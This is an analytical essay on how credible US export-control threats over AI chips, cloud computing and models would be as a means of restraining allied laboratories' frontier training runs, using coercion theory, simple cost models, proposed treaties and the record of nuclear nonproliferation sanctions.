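# Credibility of export-control threats as a restraint on allied AI training runs

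## What an export-control threat to an allied AI developer consists of

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. The United States applies them to the advanced chips that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on, most of which American companies design. In June 2026 it also applied them, for the first time, to AI models that customers use over the internet. Developers in other countries depend on both the chips and the models, so the US government could threaten to withhold them from a developer whose work it wants to stop. Most writing on AI export controls concerns China. Much less concerns threats to allied developers, meaning companies or public projects that train AI models in a US treaty ally or close security partner.

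In a hypothetical case, the leading laboratory in an allied country has built a model close to the best in the world and plans a training run several times larger than its last. It has ordered 100,000 chips, and half have arrived. Officials in Washington think the run is dangerous, perhaps because they doubt that the laboratory can control the resulting model or protect it from theft. They tell the allied government that they will block the remaining chips if the laboratory goes ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that runs most export controls, would have to carry out the threat.

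In the terms used in research on coercion, the United States is the sender of the threat and the ally is the target. The threat contains a demand (do not start the run), a penalty (no more chips) and an assurance, often unspoken, that deliveries will continue if the laboratory complies. In practice, the laboratory may be a private company that its own government has no legal power to stop. It could also split the run into smaller ones and say that it had complied. The penalty would also cost an American chipmaker a large sale.

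### The inputs that Washington could withhold

A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model among the most capable of its time. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with arbitrary values. For each batch of text or other data, the computers measure the error in the model's predictions, calculate how a small change to each weight would reduce it, and adjust the weights. Developers repeat this process for weeks or months on thousands of chips at once.

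The amount of computation a developer can do is roughly the number of chips times their speed times the days they run, so a developer denied new chips can partly compensate by running its existing ones for longer. If the laboratory in the example planned its run for 100,000 chips over 90 days, it needs 9 million chip-days. With the 50,000 chips already installed, it could do the same work in 180 days, if the smaller cluster ran as efficiently and nobody else in the company needed it. Stopping deliveries would then double the length of the run but not prevent it. A laboratory with only a tenth of its order installed would need about two and a half years, which in this field is close to a prohibition.

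Chips are of little use for training without fast memory and networking. High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and holds the weights and intermediate results, so that the processor does not sit idle waiting for data. BIS brought this memory under export control in a December 2024 rule, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Networking equipment lets thousands of chips work on one model, each doing a share of the calculation and exchanging results with the others at every step. The Indian Express's *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* describes a draft rule from early 2026, seen by Reuters, that would exempt buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips from the licence requirement only if they ran software that keeps the chips from joining a larger cluster.

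A developer short of hardware can also rent computing from cloud companies for part or all of its training. The provider can cut off this access by closing an account, so nobody has to stop a shipment. BIS has already written one control of this general kind. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can also need fresh authorisation if the operator starts using them for such customers. The rule does not target allied laboratories, but it shows that BIS can keep legal authority over a chip after delivery, although the chip would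 still physically work without authorisation.

A developer that has the weights of a strong existing model can continue training from them and save much of the computation needed to train from scratch. Two facts limit what the United States can withhold by restricting weights. American companies already rarely give anyone the weights of their best closed models, and nobody can recall open weights, which developers publish for download, once they are on foreign machines.

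A provider can cut off access to a running model at any time because it keeps the weights. Allied developers can use such models to write and debug training code, to generate practice problems and worked answers, and to grade the output of the model they are building (where the provider's terms allow it). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how US controls moved from chips to weights to running models, ending with the June 2026 order that led the American developer Anthropic to switch off two models for every user. Losing such tools would slow a laboratory's staff but would not by itself halt a training run in progress.

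The threat can also cover software and repairs. Training depends on drivers, compilers and communication libraries that the chip's maker keeps up to date. Some products also need a software key to work, and the December 2024 rule also dealt with the status of such keys. Chips routinely fail in a cluster of many thousands, so developers save copies of the weights during training, replace the broken parts and restart from the last copy. In 2026 guidance about Chinese-headquartered companies, BIS told legitimate data-centre operators that they need not stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). That wording leaves room for a later notice telling them to stop.

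The inputs differ most in how quickly their loss would harm the laboratory. A provider can end access to rented chips or running models within hours. Cutting off new chips does its damage over months, and cutting off spare parts does so gradually, as the cluster wears down. A threat is therefore much more serious before the laboratory has its hardware than when the training run is half finished.

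### How export controls reach a laboratory abroad

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or, in some cases, to release it to a foreign national. Whether a shipment needs one depends on two tests, and people who confuse them often misunderstand what the US government "already controls".

One test is jurisdiction: do the US Export Administration Regulations cover the item at all? BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter that sets their scope, gives several ways in:

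- The item is in the United States or passes through it.
- The item is of US origin, wherever in the world it now is.
- A foreign factory made it, but it contains more than a set share of controlled US content. For most goods and destinations the line is 25 per cent of the value, for a few embargoed countries it is 10 per cent, and for some sensitive items any amount is enough.
- A foreign factory made it using certain US technology or software, or using essential equipment that itself derives from such technology.

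The last of these, the foreign direct product rule, is the one that matters for AI. A chip can be designed in California, made in Taiwan and installed in Europe without ever entering the United States. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* states that goods foreigners produce with US components or technology may still fall under US regulations. The rule has several versions, each with its own list of products and of destinations or users. The version for advanced computing chips applies to destinations worldwide, and the November 2026 rule kept that reach, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

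The other test is whether a licence requirement applies to the item, given its destination, user and purpose. Often none does, and BIS states explicitly that an item can fall under the regulations and still need no licence. The same two tests apply to re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within one foreign country). Some exports that would otherwise need a licence can proceed without an individual application under a standing rule called a licence exception.

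The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the next administration never enforced, shows how far export controls can reach and how they can favour allies. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, including some weights that developers abroad produced on chips made with US technology. An ally's own model could therefore have come under American law because of the chips used to train it. The control would not have applied to open-weight models, and a licence exception would have freed companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries from most of the burden. The November 2026 rule removed both the weights control and the exception, according to Holland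 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

For most close allies, then, the United States has jurisdiction over the chips but does not generally require a licence to export them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new rule does not bar US chips from data centres in allied countries. To carry out the threat in the invented case, Washington would have to impose a licence requirement and then refuse the licence. It could impose the requirement on a whole country, since the November rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add to the list of places that need a licence for advanced chips, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Or it could send an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company without any new public rule. Under the foreign direct product rules, officials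 may even give this notice orally, as long as a written version follows within two working days. The letter would go to the chipmaker, so the laboratory might learn of it only when a delivery failed to arrive.

### Three aims that the same controls can serve

The United States uses or proposes chip controls for quite different purposes, and evidence about one carries over to another only in part.

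Keeping technology from China is the oldest and best documented purpose. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop Chinese companies and others from getting around existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries. For allies, the policy is mainly a demand about their customers. The rule also warns that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists possible consequences, including new licence requirements on chips. But Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that Washington cannot substantially slow China without the countries that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Their compliance is some evidence of American influence, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a demand to give up a project of their own, since declining to sell to a third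 party is a smaller sacrifice.

Another purpose is to extract commercial or political concessions. In August 2025 President Trump threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology firms with tariffs and restrictions on exports of US chips, as Butler (2025) reported in *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*. The draft rule of early 2026 would have allowed officials to require investment in American data centres, or security guarantees, before approving exports of 200,000 chips or more. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the rule's worldwide scope raised concerns about its use as negotiating leverage over allies. Such episodes are the closest thing to a test of whether the US government will threaten to restrict chips in a dispute with allies. The test is imperfect because a government can partly meet a demand for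 money, and a sender that wants a deal has good reason to settle, while a compromise over a training run is harder to envisage.

Restraining the ally's own training, the third purpose and the one at issue here, so far exists as argument and draft legislation. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) describes three American strategies for AI exports, which he calls control, diffusion and leverage. Supporters of control worry that each additional country at the frontier makes the race harder to manage and leaves everyone less room for careful testing. The strategy as he describes it would keep the technology within the United States and its close allies, which makes the ally part of the solution, although the reasoning behind it would seem to cover an allied laboratory as well as any other. Some supporters of leverage come nearer to restraining an ally's training. Lennart Heim and Cullen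 O'Keefe, two researchers whose work he discusses, would trade chips for safety and security conditions such as incident reporting and protection of model weights. Those conditions govern how a country develops AI but don't forbid a particular training run.

Other proposals go further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the states controlling the chip supply chain could withhold the best chips from "compute havens" to discourage unsafe development. Sanders's 2026 Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would prohibit exports of chips, networking equipment and storage for large-scale AI training to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands at home. It makes no exception for allies and gives the Secretary of Commerce no discretion. A later bill summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial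 Superintelligence Act*, lists export controls among the policies for preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world. Neither bill is law. They show that some American legislators would apply export controls to allies, but that is far from an administration doing so.

In practice the purposes mix, and an ally may not be able to tell which one is behind a threat. A government told to halt a run on safety grounds may suspect that Washington wants to protect its own companies from a competitor. If so, the promise that deliveries will continue after compliance loses much of its value, because the government would expect another demand when its developers produce another successful model.

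### What would have to be true for the threat to work

An export-control threat raises three questions: whether the United States would carry it out if the ally defied it, whether the ally would believe that, and whether the cutoff would stop the training run. The answers can differ, though people tend to treat them as a single question about how much "leverage" Washington has.

Credibility, in the sense this literature needs, is the target's estimate of how likely the sender is to act, and it depends only indirectly on Washington's intentions. A bluff can therefore succeed if the ally believes it, while a sincere threat that the ally takes for a bluff can end in a cutoff that neither side wanted. The effect of a cutoff on the training run is a separate and mostly physical matter of installed chips, other suppliers and time. The laboratory with half its chips in place might fully believe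 the threat and still go ahead, if it judged a run of 180 days to be worth the loss of future deliveries. A cutoff too weak to stop the run may still deter it, because the ally's banks, universities and armed forces also want American chips and models.

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of Washington openly threatening an ally's supplies to stop a training run. Officials may have given private warnings, but a successful one would be hard to detect because outsiders would see only a laboratory changing its plans.

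The evidence on whether such a threat is credible is indirect, and each kind has limits. Theories of coercion identify the conditions under which targets tend to believe threats, but not whether a given president meets them. Earlier American threats against allies show how such disputes have gone, but they involved other technologies, other quarrels and different stakes. The regulations establish what BIS may do, but not what it would choose to do. Counts of chips and cloud contracts help show whether a training run could continue, but they go out of date quickly. The chip bargaining of recent years and the June 2026 order give some indication of Washington's readiness to restrict friends, but neither was aimed at an ally's training run. Allied governments are spending money on alternatives to American supply, which suggests they take the risk of a cutoff seriously, but they also have industrial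 reasons for the spending.

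## Theory: when a threat to cut off supplies is believed

An ally that receives such a threat takes a risk whatever it does. If it continues the run, Washington may cut off its supplies. If it stops, Washington will probably leave it alone, but the ally can't be sure. A simple model compares the two courses with four quantities:

- B is the value of the run to the ally.
- C is the loss the ally would suffer from a cutoff.
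- p is the chance of a cutoff if the ally continues, as the ally judges it.
- q is the chance of a cutoff even if the ally stops.

An ally that continues gains B and loses C with probability p, so it expects B − pC. An ally that stops gives up B and still loses C with probability q, so it expects −qC. Stopping is the better course when −qC is larger than B − pC, which rearranges to:

(p − q) × C > B

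Credibility is p, and a strong assurance means a low q. Suppose that B is 10 and C is 40, in billions of dollars, and that the ally puts p at 0.5 and q at 0.1. The left-hand side is (0.5 − 0.1) × 40 = 16, which exceeds 10, so the ally stops. Now suppose the ally comes to suspect that Washington wants to hold back its AI industry in any case, and raises q to 0.3. The left-hand side falls to 8 and the ally continues, although the threat is as credible as before. To make the ally stop by raising p alone, Washington would have to push it above 0.55. Even a nearly certain threat can fail if punishment looks likely either way. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.7, the left-hand side is again 8.

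The ally's estimate of p should depend on what Washington would gain by acting. Once the ally has defied it, Washington does better to carry out the threat if

s × V + R > K

where V is the value to Washington of stopping the run, s is the chance that a cutoff would in fact stop it, R is the gain to its reputation, and K is the cost: lost sales, retaliation, and customers who move to other suppliers for good. With V at 30, s at 0.5, R at 5 and K at 15, the benefits come to 20 and the cutoff is worth its cost. If the laboratory already has most of its chips, s might be only 0.2. The benefits then come to 11, and Washington does better to back down. An ally that can do this sum will lower its estimate of p.

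A delay before the harm begins also weakens the threat. Suppose the loss of 40 is 2 a month for the 20 months the ally would need to find other suppliers. If it has enough chips and spare parts to carry on as normal for the first eight months, it suffers only 12 months of losses and C falls to 24. With p and q at their original values, the left-hand side is now 9.6, just under the value of the run, so the ally continues. A stockpile therefore reduces both the harm from a cutoff and Washington's reason to impose one. The run may also finish before the harm begins, in which case the ally already has the model when it negotiates.

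All these numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates to replace them. Counts of chips and contracts can give a rough idea of C and s. B depends on the value of an AI system that does not yet exist, while p and q are the private beliefs of a few officials who may have reasons to hide them. The model also treats the ally as a single decision-maker. In practice, the laboratory's owners would collect much of B, while banks, universities and armed forces would bear much of C. This matters if the government has no legal power to stop the laboratory. The model therefore cannot predict whether a particular ally would give way, but it can show whether a change in one of these quantities would make that more or less likely. It also shows why arguments based only on p are incomplete.

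### Making a costly threat believable

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) distinguished threats that announce what someone would do anyway from threats of an act that would hurt both sides and that the threatener would have no reason to carry out once defied. A threat to cut off chips can be either kind. While the laboratory is still waiting for most of its hardware, a cutoff may stop the run, so Washington has a reason to impose it. After the hardware arrives, a cutoff is mainly a punishment, and an American company bears part of the loss.

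Schelling's remedy for the harder case is commitment, in which the threatener visibly and irreversibly gives up its freedom to back down. One of his examples is an executive branch that negotiates under a law it cannot change in time, and so holds a firmer position than one free to make the best deal it can. A statute that required the Commerce Secretary to refuse licences would have this effect. Ordinary licensing discretion weakens the threat. Officials value discretion because it lets them adjust to events, but the ally can see it, and Schelling argues that any loophole visible to the target makes the threat less believable.

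A government can also stake its reputation on a threat, so that backing down would weaken its position in later disputes. Third countries will notice only if both the threat and the outcome are public, so a private warning between officials, followed by an is-informed letter to a chipmaker, puts little of the government's reputation with them at risk. It can still put the government's reputation with the ally at risk, because the two will bargain again and each will remember who gave way.

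The wording of the demand also matters. Schelling advised attaching a threat to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, because vague limits give both sides an excuse to decide that nobody crossed them. "Do not train a dangerous model" is too vague by this standard. A limit on computation is better, provided that Washington can observe it, and a limit on the number of chips in one cluster is even easier to check, although both would miss some dangerous runs and catch some harmless ones.

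Schelling also suggested breaking a large threat into small ones. In his example, a recipient of foreign aid may not believe that the donor will end its whole programme, but may well believe it will make a small cut each time funds are misused. A few such cuts make the next one more credible. Chip deliveries are easy to divide, so BIS could hold up one shipment, then a second, and release both if the laboratory paused. The drawback is that the first delay would alert the laboratory, which could then buy chips elsewhere and start early with the chips it has.

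Schelling wrote that the target's best defence is to carry out the act before anyone makes the threat or, failing that, to complete some stage that commits it to the rest. A laboratory could take early delivery of its chips, or publicly announce the run with its government's money behind it. It could also divide the work into steps too small to justify a cutoff. Since a frontier run takes months to prepare, the laboratory may be racing to commit itself before a threat is made, without the supplying country knowing.

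The cost of a chip cutoff to the United States can make the threat either less or more credible. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid and sanctions, argues that threats against aid recipients are more credible because cutting aid saves the sender money. By that logic, a threat to refuse chips is less credible, because it would lose money for companies that have lobbyists. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, traces to David Baldwin and others the view that expensive sanctions are persuasive because a bluffer would not pay for them. The two claims are compatible because a sender has a reason to back down while the costs are still ahead, but having already accepted some costs is evidence that it won't. An ally would therefore have more reason to believe a threat from BIS if BIS had just blocked a large, profitable order than if it had only made speeches.

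### Why allies may yield more and hear fewer threats

Drezner argued that economic pressure tends to work better between allies than between enemies, even though a sender may have fewer qualms about hurting an enemy. In his theory, both sides care about the immediate costs and about the disputes they expect to have later. A sender facing a rival will accept a long and costly stand-off because the rival also suffers and will be weaker in the next dispute. A sender doesn't get that benefit from weakening an ally, so it threatens a cutoff only if carrying it out would cost the ally a great deal and itself little.

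The target reasons differently. A rival that gives way hands the sender an advantage that may be used against it later, so it resists even when resisting does it great harm. An ally expects fewer serious disputes and can judge the concession more on its merits. If F is the future harm from having given way, the target's condition becomes (p − q) × C > B + F. In the original example, the left-hand side was 16 and B was 10. An ally with F at 2 stops, because 16 exceeds 12, while a rival facing the same threat with F at 8 carries on, because 16 is less than 18.

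Drezner's predictions depend on the gap between the target's costs and the sender's. When the gap is large, allies make significant concessions and rivals make moderate ones. When it is small, rivals make minor concessions and allies receive no threat. His book opens with two cases. United Nations sanctions after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990 cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, yet Iraq surrendered no Kuwaiti territory until the coalition used force. In 1991 the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to obtain a freeze on new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli government refused, but voters replaced it in June 1992, partly because of the dispute, and the new government agreed to a freeze in August. The pressure therefore worked as much through the change of government as through persuasion.

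If the theory is right, the known threats against allies are an unrepresentative sample. Senders will mostly have made them where they held a large advantage, so the success rate will overstate how well such threats work in general. Another bias lowers the rate. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, reasoned that most successful coercion should end with a threat that the sender never has to carry out, and these successes are the easiest to miss.

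The theory fits a training run less well than it fits a loan guarantee. It assumes the ally expects few similar disputes in future, but a company at the frontier has to train a new model every year or so to stay there. An ally that abandons one run to keep its chips has shown that such threats work on it, and its laboratory starts the next round further behind. Even a close ally might therefore set F nearer to the value a rival would on this issue. Much depends on whether Washington demands a single pause with a clear end or a lasting limit on what the ally may build.

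### Where the power to cut off comes from

C is large only if the ally cannot get the supplies elsewhere. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how one country comes to have that kind of control. Businesses tend to concentrate on a few suppliers or intermediaries, because those are cheapest or because everyone else already uses them. This creates a network with a few heavily used hubs, mostly in rich countries and above all in the United States. A government with authority over a hub can shut others out of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

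A government can cut others off from a hub only if it has legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to give it orders. In international finance the United States had both, and with European agreement it could exclude countries from SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet it could collect vast amounts of information, but it had no agency with the power to make American companies shut other countries out. For chips it has both, because the foreign direct product rule gives it jurisdiction and BIS can give the orders. Chip supply is also concentrated enough to be a chokepoint. Edward Fishman writes in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, and gives as an example the American company Nvidia, which has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips. Oil is the usual contrast, because it has too many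 sellers for any one of them to shut a buyer out.

A bank excluded from a payments network loses the service at once, as would a laboratory cut off from rented computing. The United States has less leverage over hardware because it controls only new deliveries.

Washington's ability to monitor a training run may matter almost as much as its ability to cut off supplies. If it can't tell whether a run has stopped, a demand to stop is of little use, and an ally that complies has reason to fear being punished by mistake. If the laboratory trains on computers rented from an American cloud company, the company can see how many chips it uses and for how long. If the laboratory trains in its own building, Washington has to rely on inspection, intelligence or trust. Good information makes it easier to maintain a gap between p and q.

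Farrell and Newman also explain why K may be unusually high against allies. The more a government exploits its hubs, the more others look for ways around them. After the United States shut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE out of its supply chains, China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. But Farrell and Newman, following Drezner, thought the greatest danger to American power was that allies would defect, because allies control some of the hubs or could plausibly build alternatives. The financial chokepoint worked when Washington and the Europeans acted together, and a threat against an ally has to work without that ally's help.

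Some allies could also retaliate. A Dutch company is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines for chip production, and two of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 cover story by Farrell and Newman in *Foreign Affairs*, describes other countries using such positions against the United States, as it has used its own against them. Retaliation would be very costly for a Dutch or Korean government because its own companies would lose sales. But Washington would still have to include the possibility in K, which it would not have to do for an ally that only buys chips.

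### The promise not to punish anyway

In May 2017 the WannaCry virus encrypted the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded a few hundred dollars to unlock each one. A week later only about 300 victims had paid. The threat was believable because the damage was already done, but victims had no reason to think that paying would bring their files back. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly uses the episode to argue that a state gives in to another state's threat only if it thinks that doing so will spare it the punishment. In the model's terms, WannaCry's victims put q close to p.

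Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma," in which the steps a sender takes to make its threat more frightening also make its promise of restraint harder to believe. He identifies three ways that even a sincere sender can end up punishing a target that complied, and a version of each could plausibly arise when a state threatens export controls to restrain an ally's AI training runs.

If the sender ties several demands to the same penalty, the target may doubt that meeting one of them will spare it. South African leaders refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they thought sanctions over apartheid would continue even if they signed. Washington has already linked chip supplies to digital taxes and to investment in American data centres, so an ally that stopped its training run might still lose its chips over something else. Pauly proposes attaching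 each demand to its own penalty, which Washington could lift separately. Washington would then lose the convenience of using chips as a general bargaining tool.

The sender may also lose control of others who can punish the target. A president can promise an ally restraint, but Congress or a successor may want to go further. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 became possible after the Obama administration separated nuclear sanctions from other disputes and legislation limited Congress's role in lifting them. As every allied government knows, the next administration reimposed the sanctions three years later.

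The remaining danger is that complying may reveal something that prompts a new demand. To prove that a run has stopped, a laboratory may have to show inspectors its chips, code and plans, and these might reveal a more advanced project. Libya had a similar worry in 2003. According to Pauly, British and American officials eased it partly by showing the Libyans how much they already knew about the weapons programme, so that a confession would tell them little new.

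The closest case to a supply cutoff is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States, so C was enormous, and the embargo was already in force. In Pauly's account, which draws on the political scientist Dale Copeland, Japanese negotiators offered substantial concessions in late August and early September, and President Roosevelt responded with further conditions. In late November, when Japan was ready to concede again, the United States made ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that no concession would bring the oil back, and they chose war. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain that decision. Japan was also an adversary with an army in China, and no ally would go to war over chips. The case is still relevant because Japan's great dependence did not make it comply once it stopped believing that concessions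 would end the embargo.

An alliance should make assurance easier, because an ally has less reason to think that Washington wants to hurt it as an end in itself. But Pauly observes that a sender in a trusting relationship struggles to make its threats credible. An alliance therefore lowers both p and q. Whether it helps depends on which falls further, and theory does not settle that.

Whether the penalty has begun also matters. Washington can keep a promise to leave deliveries alone by doing nothing, but to keep a promise to restore them it must act, perhaps against domestic opposition. Pauly therefore expects promises of sanctions relief to be harder to make credible. This counts against Schelling's method of small early cuts, because a blocked shipment raises p but also gives the ally its first chance to see whether Washington keeps its word about lifting penalties.

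*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make promises of restraint believable if AI gave it overwhelming power. The paper focuses on adversaries, who might fear for their survival, but two of the obstacles it describes apply to allies in a milder form. The balance of power may shift, so that a promise that suits Washington today no longer suits it later, and a new government may have different intentions. An ally that stops training becomes more dependent on American models just when it most needs the promise to hold.

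Their remedies are commitments that would be damaging to break and steps that make the harmful act impossible. For chips, the obvious step is to deliver a large part of the order in advance, but the laboratory would then have little reason to fear punishment whether it complied or not. A safer arrangement might be to supply the ally's hospitals, universities and armed forces under long-term licences, and make only the laboratory's own order depend on the run. This would protect the assurance but make C smaller.

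### Coalitions that deny chips to holdouts

The most developed case for using control of supply to stop training runs has a coalition rather than a single country as the sender. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would halt their own progress and bring in other countries. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 computational operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that members would move any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025,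 into monitored facilities.

A country outside the agreement could carry on developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor did. A LessWrong post by MIRI's Technical Governance Team describes how a coalition of the United States, China and their close partners could restrain such countries. Nearly all advanced chips depend on a handful of companies for their design, manufacture, memory and lithography, so the coalition could deny outsiders chips and chip-making equipment, as well as access to its cloud computers. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete, while members would get supervised access to computing and help with costs. If a country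 still pressed on, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or destroying hardware.

Much of this is consistent with the model. A treaty obligation raises p because it leaves less room for discretion than an official's decision. Chinese membership raises C by removing the most likely alternative supplier. Access to supervised computing rewards compliance directly. If that access is worth G, the ally stops when (p − q) × C + G exceeds B. In the example where weak assurance reduced the left-hand side to 8, a G of 3 would be enough to change the decision. The ally must still believe it will receive what the coalition offers.

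B also rises when everyone else halts, because a country that continues no longer has to share the gains with rivals. This makes it harder to deter. MIRI recognises that companies outside the agreement would see huge profits in continuing. Suppose the coalition raises p to 0.8 and C to 60, with q at 0.1. Then (p − q)C is 42, enough to stop a country whose B has tripled to 30. If that country holds enough chips to reduce C to 36, (p − q)C falls to about 25 and the country continues.

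Stockpiles are therefore the main weakness of a threat to cut off chips. MIRI does not say how quickly holdouts' existing chips would wear out, and a training run takes only weeks or months. A holdout denied new chips could still train the next generation of models, even if it could not train the one after that. MIRI also calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, and it keeps sabotage and force in reserve.

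Those parts fit an ally worst. Close allies have been free to buy chips in quantity, so a wealthy one is more likely to hold a useful stockpile than North Korea or Iran, the isolated states MIRI gives as precedents. The United States has promised to defend many of its allies, so a threat to destroy a data centre in one of them would hardly be believable, except perhaps in an emergency that both publics recognised. If the holdout is the Netherlands or South Korea, the coalition also lacks one of the supply chokepoints it relies on. MIRI's best argument about allies is that most countries with many chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. Combined with Drezner's reasoning, this suggests that an ally would usually join before anyone had to threaten it, but it gives much less guidance on how to stop an ally that had decided not to join.

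A narrower proposal would avoid some of these difficulties. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues for denying chips to any "compute haven" and describes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that an international agency had found compliant with its safety standards. A country that came back into compliance could buy again. Belfield argues that such chips are hard to stockpile because newer generations soon outperform them, and that countries which regulate their own developers would not want to supply an unregulated competitor.

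The design offers better assurance than a bilateral threat does. A published standard sets out what a country must do to keep its chips, and an outside agency, rather than an official in Washington, decides whether the country has complied. The penalty is credible because the suppliers have their own reasons to impose it. Stockpiled chips could still support a single training run, which needs only one generation, though Belfield is right that a country cannot stay at the frontier for long on old chips.

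The proposal would do little, however, to restrain allied training runs. It makes access to chips depend on how a country regulates training, and most close American allies with serious AI laboratories could expect to qualify. Belfield's examples of buyers who might resent the rule are the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. An ally whose competent regulator had approved a very large run would be in full compliance, and the agency would have no grounds to refuse it chips just because Washington objected to the run. To stop that run, members would have to agree on a limit that applied to everyone, which would be something like MIRI's treaty.

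Both proposals also offer an ally something in return for stopping, unlike a threat that requires only the ally to stop while American companies continue to train. Under MIRI's plan, the United States also stops and accepts verification. Under Belfield's, frontier training continues, but he suggests that the United States and its allies could eventually do it jointly, so an ally that gave up its own run would have a share in the joint project.

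Such a demand weakens the threat. B and F both rise, because stopping now means depending on American models later. The demand may also raise both p and q. An ally that sees the United States as a competitor may find the cutoff more believable, since Washington would gain from it commercially, but for the same reason it will expect a cutoff whether or not it complies. If p goes from 0.5 to 0.7 while q goes from 0.1 to 0.5, the left-hand side of the original example falls from 16 to 8, so the allied government has less reason to stop even though more people in its capital believe that Washington will act.

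Schelling described bargains in which a threat fails by itself and the sender must add a promise about its own conduct. Here the natural promise would be an American limit on training runs of the same size, with compliance open to inspection by the ally. Washington would give up far more by accepting this limit than by blocking a shipment, and American laboratories would resist it, but it would give the ally a reason to believe that the demand was about safety.

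## The record of earlier threats against allies

The United States has threatened allies with economic penalties many times. Its campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons is the closest parallel to the AI case, because some of the governments it pressed were allies developing their own nuclear technology, often with American fuel, loans or protection.

### Why successful threats are hard to count

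The raw record of nuclear sanctions looks poor. By the political scientist Nicholas Miller's count, sanctions against weapons programmes that had already begun succeeded in three of 22 cases, or about 14 per cent. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) report the count in a set of reviews of his book *Stopping the Bomb*.

Miller (2014) argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the successes of nuclear sanctions are easy to miss, as Drezner had argued about coercion in general. If a government depends heavily on the United States and believes the threat of sanctions, it never starts a weapons programme, so no sanction is imposed or counted. The governments that go ahead mostly have little to lose or want the bomb very badly, and sanctions rarely change their minds.

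Suppose that 20 governments consider a programme and 15 drop the idea for fear of sanctions. The other five go ahead, Washington imposes sanctions on all five, and one gives up. A study of imposed sanctions would find a success rate of one in five, although the policy had stopped 16 of the 20 governments. In practice, some of the 15 might have dropped the idea anyway, and researchers cannot tell which ones.

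Miller addressed this by comparing states that depended on the United States with states that did not, before and after the threat became credible. He dated the change to the late 1970s, when Congress had passed laws penalising countries for seeking the bomb and Washington had begun to apply sanctions regularly. His data covered countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, and he added a new list of sanctions episodes and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the book version, dependence meant trade, economic and military aid, and American troops in the country. After the change, dependent states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of him, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and afterwards only Iran and Iraq did, neither of which relied much on the United States.

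The reviewers accepted most of this but saw rival explanations. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970, close enough to the American laws that their effects are hard to separate, though Miller's result holds when he controls for NPT membership. Julia Macdonald noted that the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate their controls in the same decade. Jayita Sarkar objected that Washington often made exceptions. President Carter waived the rules to keep supplying fuel to India, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan he and President Reagan overlooked Pakistan's programme because they needed Pakistan's help.

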